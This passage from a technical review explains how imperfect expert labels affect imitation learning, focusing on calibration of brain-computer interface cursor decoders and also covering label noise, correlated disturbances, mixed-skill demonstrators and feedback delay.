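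This matters for devices more complicated than a cursor. Merel and colleagues simulated a monkey's arm reaching for a wand and touching it with two fingers. The arm had 26 degrees of freedom, one for each joint angle from the shoulder to the fingers. Its velocity is a list of 26 rates of change in joint angle, but the wand's location is a position in space that many arm postures would touch, so there is no single direction in which to rotate the velocity. The joints also interact, so the same bend of the elbow moves the hand differently depending on the angle of the shoulder.

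Merel and colleagues instead gave the objective to an optimal-control solver, a program that searches for the most efficient way to achieve a goal with a given physical model. At every step the solver received the positions of the arm and the wand and returned a small change for each joint, and these changes were used as the labels. The decoder improved quickly over a few reaches, and refitting it to all the accumulated data also worked well here.

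The program quickly learned how neural activity relates to shoulder movements, because most reaches involve the shoulder. It was slower to learn this for the small joints near the fingertips, which this task hardly uses. Someone who later wanted to type with the arm would start with a decoder trained on little relevant data.

The simulation shows that the training procedure can handle 26 joints, but it is weak evidence about the oracle. The simulated neurons encoded the solver's movements, so the labels were correct by construction, except in separate tests where Merel and colleagues made the encoded movements differ from the solver's. Many postures touch the wand, and a real user might prefer a different one from the posture that minimizes the solver's cost function.

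### Two results that seem to disagree

Shanechi and colleagues compared the controller model with the much simpler rotation rule in one rhesus monkey, using each for 12 days. The decoder and the updating method were the same, and only the labels differed. With the instant controller's labels, the monkey completed 26% more successful trials per minute and its reach times were 24% shorter. Neither accuracy nor the cursor's average deviation from a straight path changed significantly. The team concluded that the controller model captures the user's strategy better.

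Most other changes in the same project affected training but had little effect on the final result. Updating the decoder with every 5 milliseconds of data instead of every 90 seconds cut the time to good control from about 19 minutes to 6.5, but the eventual success rate was the same. In a two-day test, shuffling the initial decoder's parameters among the neurons made no significant difference. Early help from the computer was more important. Without it, the monkey gave up on three of eight days, often after the cursor got stuck at the edge of the screen.

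Willett, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of intention estimation methods for decoder calibration*, reached a different conclusion with data from people in the BrainGate2 clinical trial. They calibrated a velocity Kalman filter with labels from several methods, including ReFIT and an optimal feedback controller, and examined three parts of the result separately. A common form of cursor decoder shows what these parts are:

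$$v_t=\alpha\,v_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,D\,n_t$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the activity $n_t$ of perhaps 192 electrodes to a vector on the screen. The smoothing $\alpha$ determines how much of the previous velocity remains, and the gain $\beta$ sets the overall speed.

Before smoothing, the choice of labels changed how accurately the decoded arrows pointed at the target, and how their speed fell near it, by less than 5%. Average gain and smoothing, however, differed by more than 50%. In simulations these differences were largely arbitrary, because none of the methods produced the values that suited the task. Willett and colleagues concluded that the position-error vector performs about as well as more elaborate models, and that differences in gain and smoothing can distort comparisons between decoders.

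A short calculation makes their result less surprising. Suppose that neural activity depends linearly on the intended velocity $w$, so that $n=Cw+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the labels. With all quantities measured from their averages, a least-squares fit to the labels $y$ gives

$$D=\mathbb{E}[y\,n^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}=\mathbb{E}[y\,w^\top]\;C^\top\Sigma^{-1}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the electrodes' signals vary together and does not depend on the labels. The labels matter only through the $2 \times 2$ matrix $\mathbb{E}[y\,w^\top]$. If every label points where the user wants to go and the training targets cover all directions evenly, this matrix is a single number times the identity. A different rule for speed then changes that number, which acts as a gain, but does not change the directions.

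The number also can't be determined from the recordings, because doubling every intended velocity and halving $C$ gives exactly the same neural activity. An engineer who wants the right speed has to find it another way, for example by trying several gains and seeing which works best.

### Could speed settings explain both results?

Shanechi and colleagues measured how well a monkey performed with the finished decoder, which reflects the effects of its gain and smoothing. Willett and colleagues found that labels affect those two settings. Both results could therefore be correct if the controller's labels happened to give the monkey a better gain or less smoothing, without identifying the monkey's intended directions any better. This is an inference, and neither team tested it on the other's data.

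Some of the monkey data fit this explanation. If reach time falls by 24% and everything else in a trial speeds up equally, the number of trials per minute rises by about 32%. The observed rise of 26% is close to that, and accuracy stayed the same, so faster trials could account for nearly all of the improvement. Shanechi and colleagues also chose the cost-function weights, which determine the speed of the labels, to match the monkey's natural movements and then refined them by experiment, whereas the rotation rule used the speed of the existing decoder.

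However, a higher gain alone would not be enough to cut reach time by 24%. The cursor's maximum speed rose by only 6%, and a uniform 6% increase in speed would cut reach time by about 6%. Covering the same distance in 24% less time requires an average speed about 32% higher. The cursor must therefore have spent more of each reach near its maximum speed, or lost less time in some other way.

Less smoothing could have this effect, since the cursor would accelerate sooner. The length of the labels can change smoothing as well as gain. Shanechi and colleagues based their filter's assumption about how fast velocity can change on the monkey's hand movements, and kept it the same for both kinds of label. With shorter labels, a given change in firing corresponds to a smaller change in velocity, so each neuron appears more informative about small changes. The filter then smooths less, because it gives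 new spikes more weight relative to its own prediction. It is unknown whether this happened in the monkey experiment.

The comparison between the two controller versions is harder to explain in this way. Over 18 sessions, the instant version produced a 21% higher success rate than the naturalistic one, with no significant difference in maximum speed. But the two versions' labels also differ in direction. If a decoding error sends the cursor to the right, the naturalistic controller assumes the user intends to turn back gradually, so unlike the instant controller, it treats part of the error as intended. The result could therefore be evidence that this particular model of gradual turning is wrong, even if the instant controller has no advantage over labels that simply point at the target.

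Part of the benefit of ReFIT's new labels may have come from better values for the gain and smoothing. The older decoder's main fault was that it overshot, which can happen when the gain is too high or the smoothing too strong. Better settings are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because ReFIT's paths were also straighter.

The fairest test would fit a decoder to each kind of label, tune each decoder's gain and smoothing separately, and have the same users try them all in random order. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (Willett, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for the tuning. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the controller model on an ordinary cursor task depends mainly on results from one monkey. The human data give no strong reason to prefer it to the position-error vector if the speed is set properly.

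In clinical use, more than one calibration method has given good control. *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* used ReFIT for two participants and another closed-loop calibration method for a third. All three could operate the tablet, but three people with different implants are too few to compare the methods.

### Guessing the target as well

All these labels require a known target, which everyday use lacks. The decoder still needs new training data, however, because the neural signals change. Wilson and colleagues measured this change in 73 sessions with a participant called T5. When they applied a decoder to data recorded one or two weeks later, its constant drift in one direction was typically about 79% as strong as the user's hardest push towards a target. Subtracting the new average activity can remove that drift, but it cannot correct changes in the direction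 each electrode's signal represents, and those changes also accumulated within weeks.

Wilson and colleagues' method first infers the target and then applies the position-error vector. It infers the target with a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and affects what is observed. Here the unobserved state is the target, and the observations are the cursor's position and velocity. The screen is divided into a grid of 20 by 20 squares. At each 20-millisecond step, the model assumes a 99.9% chance that the target stays in the same square, with the remaining 0.1% split equally among the other squares.

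The model also assumes that the cursor usually moves roughly towards the target. The angle between the cursor's movement and the direction of the target follows a bell-shaped distribution around zero, whose narrowness $\kappa$ depends on the distance $d$ to the target:

$$\kappa(d)=\frac{\kappa_0}{1+e^{-b(d-d_0)}}$$

Far from the target, $\kappa$ is close to its maximum $\kappa_0$, so a movement in the wrong direction counts strongly against that square. Close to the target, a tiny change in position can change the angle a lot, so the model gives the angle less weight. The constants $b$ and $d_0$ control where and how sharply this weight falls.

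A search algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of targets $\hat{g}_t$ for the whole recording, using what the cursor did later as well as earlier. The new decoder is the one that minimises

$$\sum_t q_t\,\big\|(\hat{g}_t-p_t)-D\,n_t\big\|^2$$

where $q_t$ is the square of the highest probability that the model gives to any target at time $t$. Moments when the target is unclear therefore count for less.

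The labels now contain guesses about both where the user was going and how. A wrong guess about the target causes the largest label errors when the cursor is near it. If the inferred target is 2 cm to one side of the real one, the label is off by about 6 degrees when the cursor is 20 cm away, but by 45 degrees when it is 2 cm away.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method in a simulation lasting 60 days. With a decoder from the first day, adjusted only for gain, the simulated user ended up needing 9.6 seconds per target. Inferring targets once, on day 60, reduced this only to 7.9 seconds, because the old decoder's output was by then too poor to reveal where the user was going. Recalibrating every day kept the time at 1.50 seconds. Recalibration with known targets gave 1.54, so the guessed targets cost almost nothing. (The team tuned every decoder's gain each day, so that differences in speed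 would not obscure the comparison.)

A decoder can improve by learning from its own output because the user can see the cursor. When the decoder sends it the wrong way, the user tries to steer it back, and unless control is very poor, the cursor eventually reaches the target. The complete path therefore contains information about the target that no single decoded velocity does.

T5 then used the method for a month without any calibration on known targets. He generally reached targets faster with it than with a fixed decoder or with a method that realigns new neural activity to an old pattern. Wilson and colleagues also applied it to recordings of a second man, T11, made while he wrote emails, read books and browsed the web. With more data, the method came closer to the performance of a decoder trained on known targets but did not match it. Weighting by confidence, which had helped with T5's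 data, made the results worse for T11.

Wilson and colleagues also use the position-error vector to score decoders on recorded data, including T11's. They compare each decoder's output with the arrow from the cursor to the known target, which they call the ground truth. A high score therefore shows that the output matches the same guess that supplied the training labels. If T11 liked to approach buttons along a curve, a decoder that followed his wishes exactly would score lower. T5's times per target do not have this problem, since they depend on whether he reached the target.

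Distance to the target is a similarly limited measure of what the user wants. Gontier and colleagues train a program to detect control errors from neural activity, and they label a moment as an error if the cursor is moving away from the target. They point out that under this rule, a cursor spiralling slowly in towards the target would count as under good control the whole time.

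## Which errors in the expert signal cancel out and which are learned?

In the comparisons between cursor decoders, labels with the wrong speed did little harm to the cursor's direction. Other errors do more damage. Merel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch. They simulated two of them, fixed linear transformations and random noise, and only speculated about the third, errors that change with the situation.

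### Fixed rotations and stretches

Suppose every label is the user's intended velocity multiplied by the same matrix, $y = Mw$. The matrix might turn every arrow 30 degrees to the left, or double its length. For a linear decoder, the least-squares fit is then

$$D=\mathbb{E}[y\,n^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}=M\,\mathbb{E}[w\,n^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}=M D_w$$

where $D_w$ is the decoder that the same recordings would give if the labels were the true intentions. The fitted decoder estimates the intention as well as it can and then applies $M$ to the estimate. More data do not weaken the rotation, because the fit treats it as part of the relationship between neurons and movement.

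Learning a consistent error can be exactly what the user needs. Merel and colleagues use "intention" for the movement that drives the neural activity, which may differ from where the user wants the cursor to go. A user might control the cursor by imagining pushing a joystick, but always push 30 degrees to the right of the target. Labels that point straight at the target are then wrong about the push, but they teach the decoder to turn it back by 30 degrees, so the cursor goes to the target. In Merel and colleagues' simulations, a fixed linear mismatch left control as good as before, even though the decoder's output was further from the simulated user's intention. They allow for an exception when the signal is weak. If the user hardly pushes for upward movements, a decoder that stretches the upward signal back to its proper size also stretches the noise in the recording.

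Now suppose a software error mirrors the labels, so that they point right whenever the green circle is on the left. The regression works the same way and the training loss is just as low, but the cursor moves away from the circle. The decoder follows the oracle in both cases, but the oracle gave the correct direction only with the joystick, and we can't detect that difference from the training loss.

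### Steering against a constant error

Even a decoder that has learned a rotation may still be usable, because the user can see the cursor. Suppose the cursor always moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the direction of the target. Only the fraction $\cos\varphi$ of its speed brings it closer, so from a distance $d$ it arrives after a path of length

$$\frac{d}{\cos\varphi}$$

At 30 degrees the path is about 1.15 times as long as a straight line, at 60 degrees twice as long, and at 80 degrees nearly six times as long. At 90 degrees the cursor circles the target, and at larger angles it spirals away.

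The cursor reaches the target because the user keeps re-aiming from the cursor's current position. A ball, which can't be re-aimed once rolled, would get no closer than 5 cm to a target 10 cm away if it were rolled 30 degrees off course. A user who notices the rotation could do even better by aiming 30 degrees to the other side. Merel and colleagues leave such learning out of their analysis and assume that the user's neural activity keeps the same relation to intended movement.

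Feedback is less effective at correcting a constant drift, which adds the same velocity to every movement. If the user asks for a speed of 1 cm per second for each centimetre of remaining distance, and the decoder adds 1 cm per second to the left, the cursor stops 1 cm to the left of the target. That may be close enough for a large button but not for a key on a small on-screen keyboard.

### Noise in the labels and noise in the inputs

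When a policy is trained with squared error, random label errors cancel if they average to zero for every input the learner can receive. If independent labels for the same situation have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the average of 400 of them is typically off by about $20/\sqrt{400}=1$ degree.

Errors often don't average to zero at the limits of a control. A teacher who means to push a joystick fully forward can only err by pushing too little. If the joystick runs from 0 to 1 and the hand's error is equally likely to be anywhere between -0.5 and 0.5, the average recorded push is 0.875. The learner will then go slightly too slowly whenever the task calls for full speed.

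A policy trained with log loss reproduces the expert's random errors if it samples its actions. If a driver brakes for no reason at 5% of green lights, the policy learns to do the same. Always taking the most probable action removes this error, as long as the driver is right more often than wrong.

Noise in the inputs has a different effect. Suppose an expert driver steers back towards the centre of the lane in proportion to the car's true distance $x$ from it, so that the action is $\beta x$. The learner's camera measures $x+\nu$, where $\nu$ is independent noise. The best linear fit then multiplies the measured distance by

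$$\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(\nu)}$$

If signal and noise have equal variance, the policy responds half as strongly as the expert. This is sensible with such a camera, since on average half of any measured deviation is measurement error. But the car returns to the centre more slowly than the expert's, and more data of the same kind will not change that. If engineers later install a better camera, the policy will keep steering too weakly until they retrain it.

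In simulations that Merel and colleagues describe as adding noise to the intention, the noise entered the decoder's inputs but not its labels. The simulated user's intention was the oracle's vector plus a random vector, and the neurons encoded the sum. The labels remained the oracle's original vectors. At a noise level of 100%, the random vector was as long as the oracle's. The team simulated a cursor moving in three dimensions, with 10 neurons, and the 26-joint arm, with 75. In both tasks, the squared difference between the decoded movement and the noise-free oracle, summed over each reach, rose gradually with the noise.

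Regression makes some of this gradual decline unavoidable. Even with perfect recordings, if the noise in the intention has $r$ times the variance of the oracle's signal, the best linear decoder leaves a fraction $r/(1+r)$ of that signal's variance unexplained. A random arrow half as long as the oracle's ($r = 1/4$) leaves 20% unexplained, an equally long one ($r = 1$) 50%, and one twice as long ($r = 4$) 80%. The fraction can't exceed 100%, because a decoder that outputs zero leaves exactly 100% unexplained. The summed error can rise further, since a weaker response makes a reach take longer. The simulations show that training remains stable under this kind of noise, but a user would also want to know how many reaches still ended at the target.

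More electrodes would help little. Suppose ten neurons encode the same movement equally strongly, and each has independent noise with the same variance as its signal. Averaging them reduces the noise variance to a tenth, so the response shrinks only to 10/11 of its proper size. Averaging does not reduce noise in the intention, because that noise reaches all ten neurons together.

The effect of a given distance between labels and intentions thus depends on which of them varies. Labels that scatter around a steady intention do no lasting harm, but the policy learns a weaker response when the intention scatters around steady labels.

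Small errors may also matter less than the kind of expert being copied. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign patients to physicians by copying an optimisation program. Stopping the program once its plan was within 2% of the best possible roughly halved the computation, and the learned policies were about as good. A program that planned with full knowledge of future arrivals produced worse policies than one that planned for several possible futures.

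### Errors that depend on the situation

Merel and colleagues suspect that a moderate error that changes with the situation affects learning in much the same way as random noise. The oracle gives a new arrow at every step, and they see no clear way for the arrow to differ systematically from the next small movement the user intends.

A user may brake before reaching the circle while the labels still specify full speed. They may also steer around an obstacle that the labels don't account for, or react to a new target only after the labels have switched to it. These errors in the labels recur in the same form on every reach, so collecting more reaches does not average them out.

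Whether errors in the expert signal cancel depends partly on what the learner can observe. Suppose the labels point 20 degrees too far left on the left half of the screen and 20 degrees too far right on the right half. A decoder that receives only neural activity cannot tell the two halves apart. If the cursor spends equal time in both and the user makes the same movements in each, the errors in direction cancel, and the decoded arrows are only 6% too short. A decoder that also receives the cursor's position, and is flexible enough to treat the two halves differently, will learn both errors, so the added information and flexibility make the cursor worse.

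The conjecture is therefore more plausible for the simple linear decoder in Merel and colleagues' simulations than for some of the extensions they propose. Decoders that interpret the same neural activity differently depending on the arm's position, and decoders that gain parameters as data accumulate, could both learn more of a situation-dependent error. Even with the simple decoder, the braking error would not cancel out, because no other part of the reach has labels that are too slow to offset it. The same simulations could test the conjecture if the simulated user's intention differed from the oracle's in certain places, but Merel and colleagues did not try this.

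### Noise that lasts from one step to the next

Noise in the labels cancels only if it is unrelated to the inputs, and noise that persists can break this condition. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) give the example of a pilot demonstrating how to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. The recorded heading is the pilot's intended heading plus the effect of the wind. A gust that pushes the craft to the left also turns its next few recorded headings to the left. The data then contain many moments when a craft on the left turns further left, and a cloned policy can learn this as if the position caused the turn.

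A small example shows how large the effect can be. Let $s_t$ be the craft's sideways distance from the intended line. The pilot tries to correct half of it at every step, and each gust $u_t$, with variance 1, affects two successive steps:

$$a_t=-0.5\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ helped move the craft to $s_t$ and is also part of the recorded action $a_t$. In the long run, $s_t$ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with $u_{t-1}$. Behaviour cloning therefore fits a slope of $-0.5+1/4=-0.25$, so the learner corrects half as strongly as the pilot, even with unlimited data. In the same wind, the variance of the learner's position is 8, twice the pilot's.

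Swamy and colleagues find the same structure elsewhere. A shop's recorded price reflects the cost of raw materials as well as the margin the seller wanted. When a computer assists a user, the executed movement includes the assistance. In all these cases, one could ask the expert what he intended, as DAgger does, and the answer would not contain the disturbance. For a fixed set of recordings, Swamy and colleagues use *instrumental-variable regression*, a technique from econometrics.

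An instrument is a variable that helps predict the learner's input but is independent of the disturbance, and that affects the action only through the input. Here the previous position $s_{t-1}$ will do. It helps determine $s_t$, but it was already settled before the gust $u_{t-1}$ arrived. Using it in the example gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_t,s_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,s_{t-1})}=\frac{-1.5}{3}=-0.5$$

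which is the pilot's own correction. For policies that need not be linear, the corresponding condition is that the recorded action and the policy's action have the same average for every previous state:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid s_{t-1}]=\mathbb{E}[\pi(s_t)\mid s_{t-1}]$$

Swamy and colleagues propose two ways to find such a policy. DoubIL needs a simulator. It first clones a policy as usual, including the errors, and uses it to replay the step from each previous state. The replayed state contains a new gust, unrelated to the one in the recorded action, and DoubIL fits a second policy to pairs of replayed state and recorded action. Ideally the fit averages over several replays, since a single replay is a noisy version of the state the pilot faced, and noisy inputs weaken the fitted policy's response to the state. ResiduIL uses only the recordings and trains the policy against a second network,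 which is trained to predict the policy's remaining errors from the previous state. The condition holds when that network can no longer predict them.

The team tested both methods on a simulated moon lander and two simulated walking bodies. They added noise that carried over from one step to the next to the expert's actions. On the lander, both methods came closer than cloning to the actions the expert would have chosen, especially with little data. On the walking bodies, they clearly outperformed cloning and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. The noise had exactly the form that the methods assume.

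Comparing the two kinds of policy also tests for this problem. With enough data, the difference between the cloned action and the instrument-based action in a given state equals the average disturbance in that state. A large difference suggests lasting noise and shows where it is strongest, but it could also mean that the instrument is invalid or that one of the policies fits badly.

The method gets weaker the longer a disturbance lasts, because it needs an earlier state that the disturbance has not affected, and older states are less correlated with the present one. In the example, the craft's position has a correlation of 0.75 with its position one step earlier, but only 0.19 with its position three steps earlier. Swamy and colleagues' bound on the learner's shortfall grows as this correlation falls. The method cannot correct for a wind that blows from the same side during the whole recording,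 because no earlier state is free of it.

### Demonstrators of different skill

So far we have assumed that one expert produced all the actions. In practice, engineers often pool recordings from many people, some much better than others. If the engineers know which actions are good, they can give those more weight in training.

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. For some situation-action pairs, a person supplies a confidence score $r$, the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, weighting each pair by $r/\alpha$ turns the mixture into a sample of optimal behaviour. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair scored 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and a pair scored 0.1 gets 0.3.

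The first method trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then uses the scores to weight all the data. The policy learns by *adversarial imitation*, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. The second method, IC-GAIL, skips score prediction and instead mixes the policy's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the data, training the policy until the mixture matches the demonstrations.

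Wu and colleagues tested these methods on simulated bodies with data from three policies, one of them optimal, and scores for 20% of the pairs. IC-GAIL came close to optimal performance on four tasks, although the gains were smaller for a two-legged walker. Both methods also tolerated random noise in the scores. However, a classifier trained in advance supplied the scores, and the added noise was independent across scores, the kind most likely to average out. A human judge who consistently mistakes a fast style for a skilled one would be a harder test.

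Annotators may be unable to score demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, instead has the annotator compare two demonstrations at a time. If exactly one comes from an expert, the annotator puts it in the better pile and the other in the worse pile. Otherwise the two are assigned at random, one to each pile. If 20% of the demonstrations are expert, the better pile ends up 36% expert and the worse pile 4%. Neither pile is good enough to copy, but three times the distribution of the better pile minus twice that of the worse one is exactly the expert distribution, because the non-expert parts cancel. This requires knowing or estimating the expert share, and the basic calculation assumes that the annotator never mistakes a non-expert for an expert.

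*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LEOS-IL, a method that needs almost no judgements of quality but relies on knowing who produced each demonstration. Suppose 90% of Anna's actions and 10% of Ben's come from an optimal policy. A state-action pair that only the optimal policy produces will be nine times as common in Anna's data as in Ben's. LEOS-IL trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, and uses its predictions to score how likely the pair is to be optimal. It alternates between using the scores to estimate each demonstrator's skill and using those estimates to improve the scores. It then trains a policy by trial and error with the scores as the reward, and continues to correct the scores during training.

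This needs stronger assumptions about the demonstrators. They must all mix the same optimal policy with the same suboptimal one, in proportions that differ with their skill. Some pairs must be certainly optimal and others certainly not. The calculation works equally well with good and bad exchanged, so an expert has to check a few pairs to identify which group is good. Pan and colleagues used five checks, but one worked about as well.

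The LEOS-IL experiments used six simulated demonstrators. A demonstrator's skill was the share of its actions that came from the optimal policy, and skill ranged from 10% to 90% in one setting and from 5% to 15% in the other. The table gives the average rewards for a four-legged body (Ant) and a two-legged one (Walker2d). The last column shows adversarial imitation trained on only the optimal data, which nobody could pick out in practice.

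| Body and range of skill | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation, all data | LEOS-IL | Adversarial imitation, optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 10–90% | 1,342 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant, 5–15% | 1,473 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Walker2d, 10–90% | 308 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker2d, 5–15% | 437 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The suboptimal policy that supplied the bad data scored 554 on Walker2d. Cloning scored lower, possibly because it averaged two different ways of walking.

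The estimates of each demonstrator's skill were almost exact when skill varied widely, but too high when all the demonstrators were poor. On Walker2d, true skills of 5% to 15% were estimated at 18% to 29%. Poor demonstrators are hard to tell apart because most of their data look alike. A purely suboptimal pair is only about 10% less common in the best demonstrator's data than in the worst's. At first, only 43% of the Walker2d pairs that LEOS-IL labelled optimal were optimal. The corrections during practice raised this to 92%.

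Those corrections relied on information that a real project would lack. In each round, LEOS-IL keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs as examples of good behaviour, and Pan and colleagues set that share to the true proportion of optimal data. On Ant, keeping 20% instead of the correct 10% reduced the reward from 5,932 to 1,757, while keeping only 5% did almost no harm, so guessing low is safer when the proportion is unknown.

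The simulated demonstrators' data also fitted the assumptions by design, since the team made it by mixing the actions of two policies. Real people have their own bad habits, and if skilled drivers speed more often than novices, a method like this could score speeding as a sign of skill. None of these data selection methods can recover a good action that nobody demonstrated.

### Actions the teacher may have meant

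Instead of deciding which actions to trust, a learner can treat each recorded action as approximate. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write the recorded action as $a=a^*+\varepsilon$, where $a^*$ is what the teacher meant to show and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Their method, Counter-BC, considers all actions within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one as possible meanings. If $C(s,a)$ is this set, the loss is

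$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\hat{\pi}(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi(a'\mid s)$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy's own probability for each action in the set, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses one action, and any action inside the radius will do. The policy can therefore pass near the recorded actions without hitting them, and does not have to bend to fit each error. With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

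Counter-BC assumes that most of the teacher's errors are smaller than the radius, and that the intended policy is simple and consistent. In a one-dimensional test, a simulated teacher demonstrated a V-shaped function with random errors. Cloning followed the errors and produced a ragged curve. Counter-BC's curves became simpler as the radius grew, but too large a radius allows a straight line instead of the V. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a maximum length of 1 and using a radius between 0.2 and 0.5, with larger values for less skilled teachers. Training Counter-BC took about five times as long as cloning.

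Twenty people each used a joystick for two minutes to make a real robot arm play air hockey. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Sagheb and Losey trained policies on between 200 and 3,200 moments from the pooled recordings, with 50 runs per method. Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect teachers, and it needed less time per hit. One of the other methods moved the arm about as little per hit as Counter-BC did, mainly because it barely moved the arm.

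In simulations, Counter-BC usually did best with both human teachers and artificial noise. But when a simulated teacher mostly acted perfectly and occasionally made a random error, a method that favours the most common action sometimes did better, because the most common action was the correct one. With very noisy demonstrations of a car-racing game, every method performed close to chance. That test used 400 moments of training data, less than a fifth of a typical lap.

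How much of the improvement comes from recovering the teachers' intentions is unclear. The cloned policy in these tests learned both an average action and how widely the teachers' actions scattered around it, so a robot that samples from the policy reproduces the scatter. Counter-BC's loss favours a narrow spread of actions, so its policy would be steadier even if its average action were no closer to what the teachers meant. Comparing Counter-BC with the cloned policy's average action would separate the two effects.

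Counter-BC also cannot detect a consistent error. If every teacher pushes the joystick 0.2 too far to the left, the shifted policy is just as simple as the intended one and lies inside every radius, so minimizing the loss does not correct the shift. Correcting it requires some knowledge of how people err, or a second source of information about what they want.

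## What happens when the expert signal arrives late?

Suppose a user sees a cursor 3 cm short of the target, moving towards it at 20 cm per second, and sends the command "keep going". If the command arrives 150 milliseconds later, the cursor has already covered the 3 cm and is on the target, where the right command is "stop". The user responded correctly to what they saw, but the training data pair the command with the situation when it arrived, so the example is mislabelled.

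This error has a regular form. Suppose the user asks for a velocity proportional to the remaining distance, but responds to a position that is $\tau$ seconds old. If the cursor's velocity $v$ hardly changes in that time, the recorded action is

$$y_t = k\,(g-p_{t-\tau}) \approx k\,(g-p_t) + k\,\tau\,v_t$$

The first term is the action the user would want for the current position $p_t$ and target $g$. The second term pushes the cursor further in the direction it is already moving. With $k = 1$ per second, a cursor that reaches the target at 20 cm per second gets a label of 3 cm per second there instead of zero. Training on more reaches does not average this out, because a cursor near its target has usually been moving towards it. A decoder that also receives the cursor's velocity, as T15's did, can learn the extra push exactly.

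Delay can arise in three places. The expert may see the situation late, as when video from a remote robot crosses a slow network. The expert may respond late, because of reaction time or because they wait to see whether a problem resolves itself. Or the learner may see late, for example because its camera images take time to process. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) explains that, for a system that acts by itself, constant delays in observing and in acting pose the same problem and add together. In recorded training data, however, a slow expert and a slow camera can offset each other. If both lag by 150 milliseconds, each action is paired with the image that prompted it, although the resulting policy still acts 150 milliseconds behind events.

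### Aiming from a position one cannot yet see

People and animals can act on an estimate of where a moving object is now, rather than where they last saw it, especially if they are moving it themselves. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, tested whether two rhesus monkeys did this with a brain-controlled cursor. The monkeys steered the cursor to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle and succeeded nearly every time.

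The team first measured the visual delay. After a new target appeared, the neural activity took 100 milliseconds in one monkey and 133 in the other to begin pointing towards it. For each velocity command, the team then worked out the cursor position from which it would have pointed best at the target. The commands fitted the current position best. If the monkeys had aimed from the last position they could see, the best fit would have been a position 100 or 133 milliseconds old, so they were evidently predicting where the cursor was.

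A prediction like this requires some idea of how the cursor responds to neural activity. Golub and colleagues estimated that idea, the monkey's *internal model*, from the recordings. The model starts from the last cursor state the monkey could have seen and applies the neural activity since then, one 33-millisecond step at a time:

$$\tilde{x}_k=\tilde{A}\,\tilde{x}_{k-1}+\tilde{B}\,u_k+\tilde{b}$$

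Here $\tilde{x}_k$ is the position and velocity the monkey expects, and $u_k$ is the activity of the recorded neurons. The real interface follows an equation of the same form with its own $A$, $B$ and $b$. The team chose $\tilde{A}$, $\tilde{B}$ and $\tilde{b}$ so that the expected velocity pointed from the expected position to the target.

On trials left out of the fitting, the internal model explained about 65% of the cursor's aiming errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). Sometimes the cursor took a detour that made the monkey look inattentive, though under the internal model the same neural activity would have sent the cursor straight to the target. The monkey seems to have been trying to do the task with a slightly wrong idea of how the controls worked.

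Most of the mismatch lay in $\tilde{B}$, the monkey's apparent belief about which way each neuron pushes the cursor, so the 65% is not the share of errors due to delay. A version of the model that ignored how velocity carries over from step to step still explained 54% and 46% of the errors in the unsmoothed commands.

The estimate also rests on the assumption that the monkey wants to go straight to the target. The fitting looks for a model under which the neural activity aims at the targets, but it does not always find one that explains the errors. When the team shuffled the activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, the fitted models no longer explained them. The fitting assumed nothing about the intended speeds, so these provide a partly independent check. According to the internal model, the monkeys wanted to hold the cursor stiller at the start of each trial, and move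 it faster afterwards, than the interface allowed. When the team altered the interface for one monkey, that monkey's internal model gradually shifted towards the new interface, though some mismatch remained.

### Which position should the label use?

With a delay, the position-error vector could start from where the cursor is, where the user last saw it, or where the user believes it is. If the label should represent what the user is trying to do, the vector should start from the believed position.

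For a practised user, that may be close to the actual position. If so, labels computed without allowing for delay are nearly right, and the optimal-control oracle's assumption of instant feedback is more realistic than it sounds. Shifting every label back by the visual delay would then add an error. At 20 cm per second, a 100-millisecond shift moves the starting point by 2 cm, which turns the arrow by 22 degrees if the cursor is passing 5 cm to the side of the target.

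On nearly straight reaches, though, the shift hardly matters, because the target lies in almost the same direction from every recent position. Golub and colleagues also fitted a model to labels that started from the last visible position, and its errors on new trials were similar to those of the full model. However, its commands pointed most accurately at the target from positions more recent than its labels assumed. The shift was therefore too large, but it did little harm in this task. The choice of starting position would probably matter more with moving targets or curved paths.

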